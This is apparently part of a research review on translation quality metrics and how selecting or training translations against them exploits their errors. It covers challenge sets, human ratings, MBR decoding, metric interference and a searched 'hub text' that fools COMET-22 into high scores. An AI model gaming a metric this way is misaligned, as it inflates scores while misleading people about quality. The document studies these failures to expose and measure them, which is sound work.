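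SSA-MTE contains human ratings of how well six translation systems preserved the meaning of texts, with no planted errors. Its 11 language pairs combine African languages with English, French or Portuguese. Most metrics had rank correlations with these ratings below 0.4, and for Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, correlations fell to around 0.1. The simple metric chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest learned metric in the comparison. If a correlation of 0.1 also held among the candidates for a single source text, the normal model would predict that choosing the highest-scoring of 128 candidates raises quality by only about 0.26 standard deviations and the metric score by ten times as much. The learned metrics would therefore be poor objectives for these languages even if they had no particular flaw to exploit.

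### The 2026 round

Machine Translate, a website that contributors to the field edit together, lists the conference programme on its page *WMT26*. Several papers in the programme go beyond single errors to examine structural reasons why a metric cannot detect them.

QEbreak, by Maksim Silchenko, is an audit of whether metrics penalise omissions and additions equally. Silchenko preregistered it, committing to the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the results. This precaution is useful in a contest where participants are told to find where metrics fail, since a Breaker who tries 50 kinds of error and submits the three most damaging ones will make any metric look bad. An asymmetry between omissions and additions would matter for optimisation even if each penalty seemed reasonable on its own. If a metric penalises a missing clause less than a superfluous one, shorter translations have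 an advantage, and a model trained on the metric could raise its score by leaving out whatever is hard to translate.

*Obligatory Slots*, by Thavarasa, Thevakumar and Sukumar, argues in its subtitle that without a reference, "dropping a distinction the source never made is free". Many languages require a choice that the source leaves open. Tamil, for example, has one word for a "we" that includes the listener and another for a "we" that does not. A model that always uses the inclusive word loses this distinction, but a QE metric can compare the word only with the English "we", which fits both. Context sometimes shows which word is right, and a reference by a translator who knew the context would then reveal the error. When that information is absent from the metric's input, a better network or more human ratings would not help.

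A metric's tokeniser, which cuts a text into the pieces that a neural network takes as input, can also delete information. *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes*, by Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul, examines this problem. If the tokeniser deletes a character, two translations that differ only in that character become the same input and must receive the same score. Fixing this requires changing the tokeniser. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) examines a related distortion, in which the way COMET's tokeniser handles Indic scripts affects the scores, and supplies a correction. Without the correction, the distortion affects the ranking of systems that translate into languages written in those scripts.

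GAMBIT+ was followed in 2026 by the same five researchers' benchmark of gender bias across occupations. The programme also lists AGGREE, a challenge set for segment-level scoring by Griesbeck and Geierhos, and FECE, by Ding and Duan, which tests error correction.

Outside the contest, *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) shows how unevenly a metric can detect errors within one language pair. Every metric in the test scored the original translation above both an unrelated one and a version with its words shuffled. The metrics had blind spots for wrong tenses, wrong titles and words given their modern Chinese meaning instead of the older one intended. None was reliable for all kinds of error, though nearly all tolerated harmless variation, such as a different format for names. Selecting translations with such a metric would help avoid nonsense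 but could still favour a fluent sentence that gets an emperor's title wrong.

Most planted errors also fit inside one sentence, but developers are moving to translating and scoring whole documents. A sentence-level metric can score a longer text, but it is unclear whether the score reflects anything beyond the quality of the separate sentences. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) provides a method for generating pairs of documents that test coherence and consistency.

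### One text for every source

A challenge set tests how a metric scores a known kind of error, while an attacker can search for whatever text scores highest. Such tests can also help attackers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) warned that some of its own stress tests, such as copying the source text into the output, could be used to cheat in an evaluation.

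In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched for a text that COMET-22 would rate highly as a translation of anything. COMET-22 computes its score from vectors, and in spaces with many dimensions some vectors, known as hubs, are close to many others, so they looked for a text whose vector acts as a hub. Using WMT23 data, they searched for the string with the highest average score, separately for English–Japanese and English–German. They then used each string as the translation of every WMT24 segment in its language pair. For comparison, they also translated each segment with M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters.

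| Output on WMT24 | COMET, English–Japanese | chrF, English–Japanese | COMET, English–German | chrF, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Text from the middle of the search | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Final hub text | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The final Japanese hub text is gibberish in several scripts, yet it beat M2M100 by 7.7 points. Its scores varied much less from segment to segment, with a standard deviation of 6.9 against 15.4 for M2M100, so the high average does not come from a few high-scoring segments. The text from the middle of the search reads as natural Japanese. It scored 61.3, which is well below M2M100 but still high for a sentence unrelated to nearly every source.

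Deguchi and colleagues also added the hub text to the WMT23 English–Japanese ranking, where it scored 83.1, ahead of ANVITA, KYB, AIRC and three other systems. The comparison favours the hub text, because they had optimised it on those same segments. Still, WMT24 used COMET in deciding which systems human raters would evaluate, so an entry like this might have displaced a real system.

Other results in the paper suggest that the danger is limited. The best system in the WMT23 ranking scored 88.2, so a strong model's real translations usually outscore the hub text, and COMET would seldom pick the hub text over them. The English–Japanese text scored only 60.7 to 63.4 in three other translation directions, below M2M100 in each. Finding it took 140 token replacements, and for each one the search tried about 250,000 tokens against 2,074 sentence pairs. That is some 73 billion scores, compared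 with 128 for reranking one pool. chrF also exposes the text immediately, as would a check that the output is in the right language. Deguchi and colleagues answer that many people filter data or rank systems by COMET alone.

The search was approximate, so better hub texts may exist. Before converting its result into words, the method found vectors that scored 91.1 and 97.1 on the WMT24 data, though no text may correspond to them. Deguchi and colleagues tested only COMET-22. A follow-up, *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026), found the same weakness in CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A single text matched many images at least as well as captions written by people. This suggests that the weakness comes from comparing separately computed vectors. MetricX and language models used as judges read the translation together with the source or reference, so they would have to be tested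 before either result could be applied to them.

### From a failed item to an exploited metric

A failed item shows that the metric has a blind spot. Optimisation exploits it only if the translation model produces the flaw and the flawed candidate outscores every good candidate in the pool, whereas the challenge set compared it with only one. The hub text fails the first condition in reranking, because a translation model is unlikely to sample that string. But models readily produce drifting translations and wrong numbers and names, and researchers have also found wrong numbers and names in the output of MBR decoding with COMET.

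An error that the model rarely makes does limited damage through reranking, because few candidate pools contain it. Training can do more damage because it keeps sampling from the updated model, so it can reach texts that the starting model would almost never have produced.

Passing a challenge set is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a metric prefers the good translation in 95% of pairs, and a pool contains one good candidate and 20 flawed ones. If the 20 comparisons were independent, the good candidate would beat all of them only 36% of the time. The comparisons are in fact linked, because a good candidate with an unusually high score tends to win them all, but a 95% pass rate on pairs is still much weaker evidence of reliability on a pool. A challenge set also covers only the errors that someone thought to plant. No Breaker would have written a hub text before anyone had seen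 one, and training against a metric has produced similar universal translations without anyone designing them.

The challenge sets described here all use fixed translations, so they do not test whether failures on a challenge set predict failures under optimisation. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) treats agreement with people and resistance to gaming as separate properties, but for text such as summaries and answers to questions, not for translation. A direct test would take about ten metrics with known pass rates for each kind of error, use each to rerank the same candidate pools, and have people count the errors in the translations each metric ranks first. If pass rates are useful predictors, the metrics that fail most often on changed numbers should select translations with the most wrong numbers. The counts would have to be compared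 with the error rate in the pools to distinguish metrics that favour an error from those that are insensitive to it.

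## Decoding experiments: choosing the highest-scoring candidate

A decoding experiment leaves the translation model unchanged and varies only how a translation is chosen. Researchers select the candidate with the highest metric score, and people compare it with the model's default translation. The default usually comes from beam search, which builds a translation piece by piece and keeps the few most probable partial versions at each step, or from greedy decoding, which keeps only one. If the selected translation scores higher than the default on the metric but people rate it lower, selection has exploited the metric's errors.

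### The early case for selection

The first human ratings of translations chosen by learned metrics were encouraging. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) trained 375-million-parameter models to translate between English and German. They drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence of the WMT21 news test and applied MBR decoding with five metrics. Nine professional translators marked errors using MQM. The table gives the English–German results, with BLEU and BLEURT computed against a human reference.

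| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

Only the two versions of BLEURT beat beam search significantly, lowering the penalty by about a fifth. With v0.2, major errors fell from 151 to 98 for inappropriate terminology, from 70 to 58 for mistranslation and from 18 to 7 for omission, so the gain was not limited to smoother wording. In the other direction, German–English, the penalty fell from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference was not significant.

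In the same table, BLEURT v0.2 scored the translations it selected 3.4 points above the human translation, although the raters gave the selected translations more than four times the human translation's penalty. Selection had improved the translations, but the metric greatly overestimated their quality.

MBR decoding can fail either because the other candidates may be poor substitutes for a real reference or because the metric may misjudge the translation even when it has a good reference. Freitag and colleagues checked the first possibility by ranking all 1,000 candidates by their BLEURT score against a human reference. The MBR pick had a median rank of 8, compared with 181 for the beam search output. The candidates therefore worked as substitutes for a reference, at least with this model, and most of the remaining risk lay in BLEURT itself.

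MBR decoding raised professional translators' ratings of the larger model's output from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6, but lowered their ratings of a weaker, 93-million-parameter model's output from 4.31 to 3.55. The weaker model's BLEURT score still rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5. Replacing only the larger model's stand-in references with the weaker model's lowered BLEURT from 79.0 to 76.2, while replacing only its candidates lowered it to 73.0.

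QE reranking did badly even with the large model. Translations chosen by the 2020 version of COMET-QE, a forerunner of CometKiwi, received a rating of 4.05, and those chosen by the 2021 version received 3.44, both below beam search at 4.47. The 2021 version still scored its own choices above a human translation, even though some had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that random sampling had put such texts into the pool. They also suggest that MBR decoding offers some protection because it scores each candidate against the others, so a text unlike the rest scores badly, whereas a QE metric scores each candidate separately.

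Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared four ways of selecting:

- reranking with COMET-QE alone;
- tuned reranking, which adds up four QE metrics and the translation model's own log-probability, with weights chosen to maximise COMET on separate data;
- MBR decoding with COMET;
- tuned reranking to shorten the list, followed by MBR decoding.

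Reranking used 200 candidates, and MBR decoding used 50. Professional translators rated 300 sentences per language pair from 1 (no shared meaning) to 5 (perfect). An asterisk marks ratings significantly higher than those for beam search.

| Selection | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
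| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score in all four columns but never improved the human rating. For English–Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621 while the human rating dropped by more than a third of a point. In a second round of ratings, which used MQM (100 means no errors), the English–Russian score also fell, from 79.78 to 76.25, and critical errors, the most severe kind, rose from 49 to 80. On the same sentences, tuned reranking scored 85.97 and the two-stage method 86.78.

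For English–German with the large model, no method was significantly better than beam search in either round, and MBR decoding with COMET scored slightly lower in both. The case for selection thus always depended on the setup. It was strongest for MBR decoding with BLEURT in one translation direction and for methods that used several metrics, while selection with a single QE metric had already failed.

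### COMET as its own test

If selection amplifies a metric's errors, researchers can find those errors by examining the selected translations. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) uses this approach on two versions of COMET that predate COMET-22, one trained on DA ratings and the other on MQM.

They first drew 100 random samples per sentence from ordinary German–English and English–German models, using the WMT21 news test, which has two human translations of each source. They then ran MBR decoding on the same samples with BLEU, chrF++ (a relative of chrF that also counts words) and each of the two versions of COMET. Comparing the results, they noticed that the translations selected with COMET often had a wrong number or name. In one, the year a musician left his band changed from 1970 to 1980. In another,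 the name of the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene".

To see whether this was common, they used a script to extract all numbers and compared those in each chosen translation with those in the source. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the translation's numbers that occur in the source) and recall (the share of the source's numbers that occur in the translation). They compared people's names with those in the reference instead. All figures are percentages.

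| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (DA) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
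| MBR with retrained COMET (DA) | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Correct translations can also score below 100, since the script counts "15:00" for "3 pm" as a mismatch, so Amrhein and Sennrich checked every flagged number by hand. They found genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the DA version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version. False alarms were about equally common with each metric, so they do not explain the gap.

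These counts could still mislead, because a pick with a wrong number may have been the best candidate in other respects. Amrhein and Sennrich isolated the number with a sensitivity test. They took a human translation y, made a single change to get y′, and compared the average COMET scores of the two against the same 100 samples s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>100</sub>:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\big[u(x, y', s_j) - u(x, y, s_j)\big]$$

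Numbers were changed by adding, deleting or replacing one digit, or by replacing the whole number. Names and ordinary nouns were changed in the same way, with letters instead of digits. On average, the score fell by 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed noun. Replacing one digit lowered the score least, by 0.011 for English–German. By comparison, an unrelated sentence lowered it by 1.3 to 1.6. Drops larger than 1 are possible because this version of COMET was trained on standardised ratings, so its scores are not confined to the range 0 to 1.

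Swapping one human translation for the other, a harmless change of wording, moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average. A wrong number lowered it by a third as much. In a pool of 100 candidates, a translation with a wrong number but higher-scoring phrasing will often beat one with the right number.

This also explains an apparent contradiction with a WMT21 challenge set, in which COMET mostly preferred a correct human translation to one with swapped numbers. A small penalty for wrong numbers is enough to decide between two nearly identical texts, but other differences between candidates easily outweigh it.

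The samples used as references were often poor, which might have made COMET less sensitive to errors. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with the two human translations as references and changed the beam search output instead. The penalties grew to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. COMET was more sensitive when used as intended, but it still penalised changes to numbers and names less than changes to nouns.

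They then tried to make COMET more sensitive to errors in numbers and names. They added about 61,000 synthetic examples with an altered number or name to its 640,000 training examples, and lowered the human rating of each synthetic example by a fixed amount. The largest reduction, 0.8 standardised points, made COMET more sensitive to several kinds of changed number and name than to changed nouns, though a replaced digit still lowered the score much less than a replaced letter in a noun. The last row of the table shows the effect on selection. All four figures improved, the one for names in English–German by more than six points, but the better of the two overlap metrics still beat the retrained COMET in every column. Adding more synthetic data did not improve the results further.

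Throughout these repairs, COMET's system-level correlation with human ratings stayed within 0.006 of the original. The original and repaired versions would therefore have looked almost interchangeable in an ordinary meta-evaluation, but they differed clearly in the errors they let through when used for MBR decoding. The experiment covers one metric, one language pair and rather weak translation models, whose candidate pools probably contain more wrong numbers than those of stronger models.

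### Gemini and the failure of single metrics

By 2024, developers were translating with large language models and had newer metrics. Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 candidate translations per source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, using epsilon sampling, which excludes words whose probability is below a small threshold. They selected among these using many metrics, by either MBR decoding or QE reranking, and compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding.

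Selecting candidates with MetricX reduced the MetricX penalty by 58%, from 1.58 to 0.656. MetricX predicts penalties on the MQM scale, so this amounts to a prediction that raters would find almost one fewer minor error per segment. chrF, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 57.2 to 50.3. Neither change shows whether quality improved, because the candidates were chosen for their MetricX scores and better translations can overlap less with the reference. In the experiment with BLEURT, BLEU had fallen by nine points while professional translators saw an improvement.

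Kovacs and colleagues therefore collected MQM ratings for 400 segments in each of six language pairs. Selection by a single metric did not beat greedy decoding overall. Each segment had only one rater, so the study could have missed a small improvement, but probably not the 0.92 points that MetricX predicted. Even if the difference between the ratings of two translations of a segment had a standard deviation of 5 points, a generous guess, the average over 2,400 segments would have a standard error of about 0.1. Most of the fall in the MetricX penalty must therefore have come from the metric's errors.

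What did beat greedy decoding was an ensemble, a group of metrics that select together. Because their scales differ, the method uses ranks. Each of K metrics ranks all candidates in the pool, and the candidate with the best average rank wins:

$$\hat y = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{rank}_k(y)$$

Take two of 128 candidates, with invented ranks from three metrics:

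| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with a wrong name | 1 | 58 | 40 | 33 |
| Correct, slightly stiff | 6 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

Metric 1 alone would have chosen the wrong name. The ensemble limits the effect of this mistake because Metric 1 can only rank a candidate first, no matter how much it overrates that candidate. If the ensemble averaged raw scores instead, one extreme score could still determine the choice.

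The normal model from the theory section gives an idea of the possible gain. Let each metric have correlation r with quality among the candidates, and let the errors of any two metrics have correlation ρ. The average of K such metrics then correlates with quality at

$$r_K = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)\,\dfrac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}}$$

With r = 0.3, choosing from 128 candidates with one metric raises quality by 0.78 standard deviations. Five metrics with unrelated errors would raise it by 1.50. The gain falls to 0.98 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.81 if the correlation is 0.9, hardly more than with one metric. Learned metrics mostly train on the same WMT ratings and often start from similar language models, so their errors are substantially correlated, and combining them may improve quality little while adding computing time.

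Fernandes and colleagues had reported a similar result two years earlier with tuned reranking. Their method combined four QE metrics with the model's own probability and did much better than COMET-QE alone, although the combination was tuned towards COMET. In both experiments, a candidate had to score well on several measures to be chosen. An ensemble can still fail when all its metrics miss the same errors, and because of metric interference, the failure would not show in their scores.

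### Why the results differ

MBR decoding improved translations with BLEURT in 2021 but not with newer metrics in 2024. Part of this contrast comes from remembering only the best early results. BLEURT's improvement was significant in one of two translation directions, and MBR decoding with COMET was significantly better in two of the four columns above, both with small models. An overall improvement in a study of six language pairs is harder to show.

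The strength of the translation model is the only factor that an experiment deliberately varied. Freitag and colleagues found that a weaker model turned a gain into a loss. A weak model cannot by itself explain the failure with Gemini, which was surely a better translator than either of their models. But a strong model also leaves fewer errors for selection to remove. The English–German beam search output had many, with a penalty of 2.03 compared with 0.39 for a human translation.

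Newer human ratings are consistent with these findings. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 candidates with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept the one that CometKiwi-22 scored highest. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each model on the 0–100 ESA scale.

| Model size (parameters) | One candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
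|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference received 73.5. Reranking with a single QE metric helped at every size, though the three larger models gained less than the two smallest. The 7-billion-parameter model was rated lower than the 3-billion one, which suggests that the figures are rough. A gain of five points on 50 segments is uncertain, but the gains for the smaller models are too large to dismiss.

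These results don't directly contradict the Gemini study, because the two studies used different baselines. Tan and colleagues measured the gain over one random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues measured it over greedy decoding, which avoids many of the unlucky word choices that random sampling makes. In the normal model, choosing by a metric with r = 0.3 raises quality 0.78 standard deviations above the average sample. If the greedy translation is 0.9 above that average (an invented figure), the metric's pick is worse than the greedy translation, though still much better than a random sample. Greedy decoding alone would probably have produced some of the gain in the table, but how much is unknown because nobody rated greedy output in that experiment.

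The other differences are harder to weigh:

- **Pool.** The early BLEURT experiment used 1,000 candidates and the Gemini experiment 128, so sheer optimisation pressure would predict the opposite of what happened. Epsilon sampling may have removed the worst candidates from Gemini's pool, leaving a metric with finer distinctions to make, at which it may be worse. This is conjecture.
- **Languages.** The early gains came from translation between English and German, Russian or French, for which metrics have had plenty of ratings to learn from. Metrics may be easier to exploit elsewhere, and the example of Icelandic below supports this, but none of the studies held the translation model's quality constant while changing the language.
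- **Raters.** One rating per segment adds noise. It makes a real gain harder to detect, but it does not push the average in either direction.
- **Metric.** BLEURT and MetricX never chose from the same pool under the same raters in these experiments, so a difference in how exploitable they are remains possible.

Tan and colleagues also tested English–Icelandic. As the pool grew, all the neural metrics rose steadily, but BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every translation model except the largest. The selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, which lower overlap scores but evidently did not lower the neural scores. In one example, CometKiwi scored a single sample at 0.298 and the best of four at 0.311, although both are nonsense resembling Icelandic. Nobody collected human ratings for this pair, but the text is bad enough to see without them that selection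 had failed. The translation models were weak in Icelandic, as the 93-million-parameter model was in German, and a larger pool cannot be put to good use when the metric cannot distinguish bad translations from worse ones.

For the better-covered languages, BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, while the neural metrics were still rising at 1,024. Human ratings exist only for the smallest and largest candidate pools. They rule out a collapse in quality for English–Japanese, but quality may have peaked at an intermediate pool size and then declined.

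### Voting instead of scoring

All these methods score each candidate and keep the one with the highest score. The University of Amsterdam's entry to WMT26, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used a tournament instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text, then revised its latest version seven times, which gave eight candidates per model. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the candidates two at a time and named the better one or declared a tie.

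To cancel out any preference for whichever translation comes first, the team had every pair judged twice, in both orders. Let S[i, j] be 1 if candidate i wins when listed before j, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The total for candidate i is

$$\text{score}[i] = \sum_{j \ne i} S[i,j] - \sum_{j \ne i} S[j,i]$$

A candidate that beats another in both orders gains 2 points. If the judge picks whichever comes first both times, the two results cancel. The candidate with the most points wins, a rule Ramon Llull proposed for elections in the thirteenth century. To save computation, the team ran a full tournament among each model's eight candidates, then compared only the winner from each model with the other model's candidates. This took 142 comparisons per text instead of 240.

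Before entering, the team tested the judge on WMT25 data with human ESA ratings, using 198 English–Chinese and 200 English–Russian texts. For each text, they randomly drew eight translations from the outputs of up to 18 systems. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge's preferences and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, and how often each method chose the translation people rated best. Random guessing would score about 0 on the first measure and 12.5% on the second.

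| Judge or metric | Tau, English–Chinese | Best one found | Tau, English–Russian | Best one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 22.4 | 20.2% | 30.6 | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise | 20.8 | 19.7% | 30.8 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pairwise | 16.7 | 21.7% | 22.4 | 29.5% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6 | 15.2% | 2.2 | 11.0% |

The best QE metric on tau, a large version of CometKiwi from 2023, reached only 5.2 and 8.6. Without ties, a tau of 22.4 would mean that the judge ordered 61% of pairs as people did, and a tau of 5.2 would mean that the metric did so for 53%. The judge's lead in finding the single best translation, which is what selection requires, was large for Russian but only two points for Chinese. Position bias depended on the model. Reversing the order of the candidates changed the verdict in 13.5% of Chinese comparisons for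 Gemini 3.5 Flash and 51.4% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

CometKiwi-22 performed close to chance here, yet using it to choose translations clearly raised the English–Japanese ratings. One likely reason is that random samples from a small model can be very bad, and a crude metric is enough to avoid the worst ones. Leading systems rarely make such obvious mistakes, so a metric must make finer distinctions between their translations. This would also help explain why a single metric achieved so little with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

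It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from voting. The test replaced both small trained metrics with large language models and single scores with comparisons, but did not test the same language models with single scores. It also used translations from different systems, which probably vary more than eight successive revisions by one model. Agreement on fixed translations also does not show how the judge's own preferences affect what it selects. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote half the candidates it judged, and if it favours its own style, judging each pair in both orders does not correct that.

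## Cross-metric experiments: checking an optimised system with a different metric

Researchers who optimise a system for one metric usually evaluate it with another. In the reranking experiment with Qwen2.5 models, Tan and colleagues used CometKiwi-22 only to select translations and scored the results with BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and ReMedy. Using a second metric costs far less than hiring human raters, but the check is sound only if the two metrics have nothing in common except their agreement with human judgements. If both overrate the same bad translations, selecting translations with one metric also raises their scores on the other.

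The normal model from the theory section shows how much this matters. Let metric A select the best of n candidates and metric B check the result. Their correlations with quality are r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ. The expected rise in B, in standard deviations, is

$$\Delta B = m(n)\left[\,r_A r_B + \rho\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}\,\right]$$

The first term reflects better translations and the second reflects shared errors. With 128 candidates and each metric's correlation with quality at 0.3, quality rises by 0.78. Metric B rises by 0.23 if the metrics' errors are unrelated and by 1.4 if their correlation, ρ, is 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, B would rise by 1.2 even if A had no correlation with quality, so A would pass the check despite being worthless.

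### Interference through training data

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) defined metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. A metric M normally scores a system's translation h(x) as M(x, h(x), r), given a source x and a reference r. Under interference the score becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r), where M′ is a metric that influenced the translation and is either M itself or a metric with correlated errors. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished candidates, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric affects the model's parameters, through filtered training data or tuning. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and tested one case of each.

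For the indirect case, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by highest score on one of three QE metrics. The table shows the results for English–Chinese on the WMT23 test set.

| Training data chosen by | chrF | BLEURT | COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 | xCOMET (QE) | MetricX-QE (lower is better) |
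|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.4 | 59.7 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.6 | 62.7 | 79.3 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.1 | 59.1 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 61.9 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

For English–Chinese, the model trained on each QE metric's selection scored best on that metric, so these metrics can't be used to decide which filter is best. In the other three directions (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English), the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on all nine metrics with a single exception, and it beat the rival models on their own QE metrics.

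For English–German, checking with other metrics revealed that xCOMET was a bad filter for training data. Training on its selection raised the xCOMET QE score from 61.2 to 63.0, but chrF fell from 50.8 to 39.6 and the MetricX-QE penalty rose from 6.65 to 10.06. xCOMET and MetricX each selected 80,000 pairs, and the overlap figures imply that only about 30 were in both selections, whereas two random selections would share about 640. Learned metrics may score most translations similarly and still select completely different ones as the best in a huge pool, which makes each more useful as a check on the other.

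### Interference through decoding

For the direct case, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per source text from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and applied MBR decoding with four metrics. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Decoding | chrF | BLEURT | COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 72.89 | 87.22 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
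| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 72.78 | 87.15 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 72.79 | 87.17 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 72.55 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 74.33 | 87.06 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

COMET decoding raised CometKiwi and MetricX scores but lowered BLEURT and chrF scores, so whether it appears to improve translation depends on the metric used to check it. The loss in BLEURT nearly disappeared with 50 candidates or with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower, and in the other three directions, decoding with either COMET or BLEURT raised the score on the other. The loss in chrF appeared in every setting.

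Language models used as judges gave similar results. Pombal and colleagues ran MBR decoding for Chinese–English with two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Selecting translations with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and the InstructScore score slightly, but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8. Selecting with InstructScore also raised both judges' scores and lowered COMET. A developer who used one judge to check the other would therefore have seen an improvement in both cases, despite the drop in COMET.

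To find where the disagreement comes from, Pombal and colleagues compared the metrics on individual segments. They first replaced Tower-7B with Tower-70B, both with greedy decoding, as an example of an improvement not driven by any metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on over 70% of segments. They then compared Tower-7B under COMET decoding with Tower-7B under greedy decoding. The two metrics still agreed on about 63% of segments, but on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. The overall rate of agreement changed little, but in most of the disagreements COMET was the metric that improved. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Decoding with BLEURT also raised COMET above the level that chrF would predict, though by less.

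The same distortion appeared against human scores. For WMT24 English–Chinese, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-4, which raters had judged best, and Tower-70B with COMET decoding against four other systems that had not used COMET. For a given difference in human scores, the COMET difference was more favourable to Tower than to GPT-4. This is the only part of the analysis with human ratings, and it doesn't isolate the effect of decoding, because GPT-4 and Tower differ in many other ways. COMET might also overrate Tower's greedy output.

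### Why metrics share errors

Learned metrics share much of their training data. Pombal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between different metrics' scores across Chinese translations of the same English source. It was 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT, 0.67 between COMET and chrF, 0.56 between COMET and CometKiwi, and 0.35 between CometKiwi and chrF.

Such figures reflect both the metrics' shared errors and their shared success at recognising good translations. The normal model can separate the two if we assume a level of accuracy for each metric. If COMET and BLEURT each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, their accuracy contributes 0.25 to the correlation between them, and their errors must have a correlation of about 0.67.

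COMET's high correlation with chrF is more surprising, since chrF has no training data. Both metrics compare a translation with the same reference, so both give higher scores to translations that happen to use the reference's words. MBR decoding cannot exploit this shared error because it has no access to the real reference. That may be why COMET decoding lowered chrF despite the correlation. Agreement on ordinary translations is therefore a poor guide to which metrics will rise together when translations are selected using one of them.

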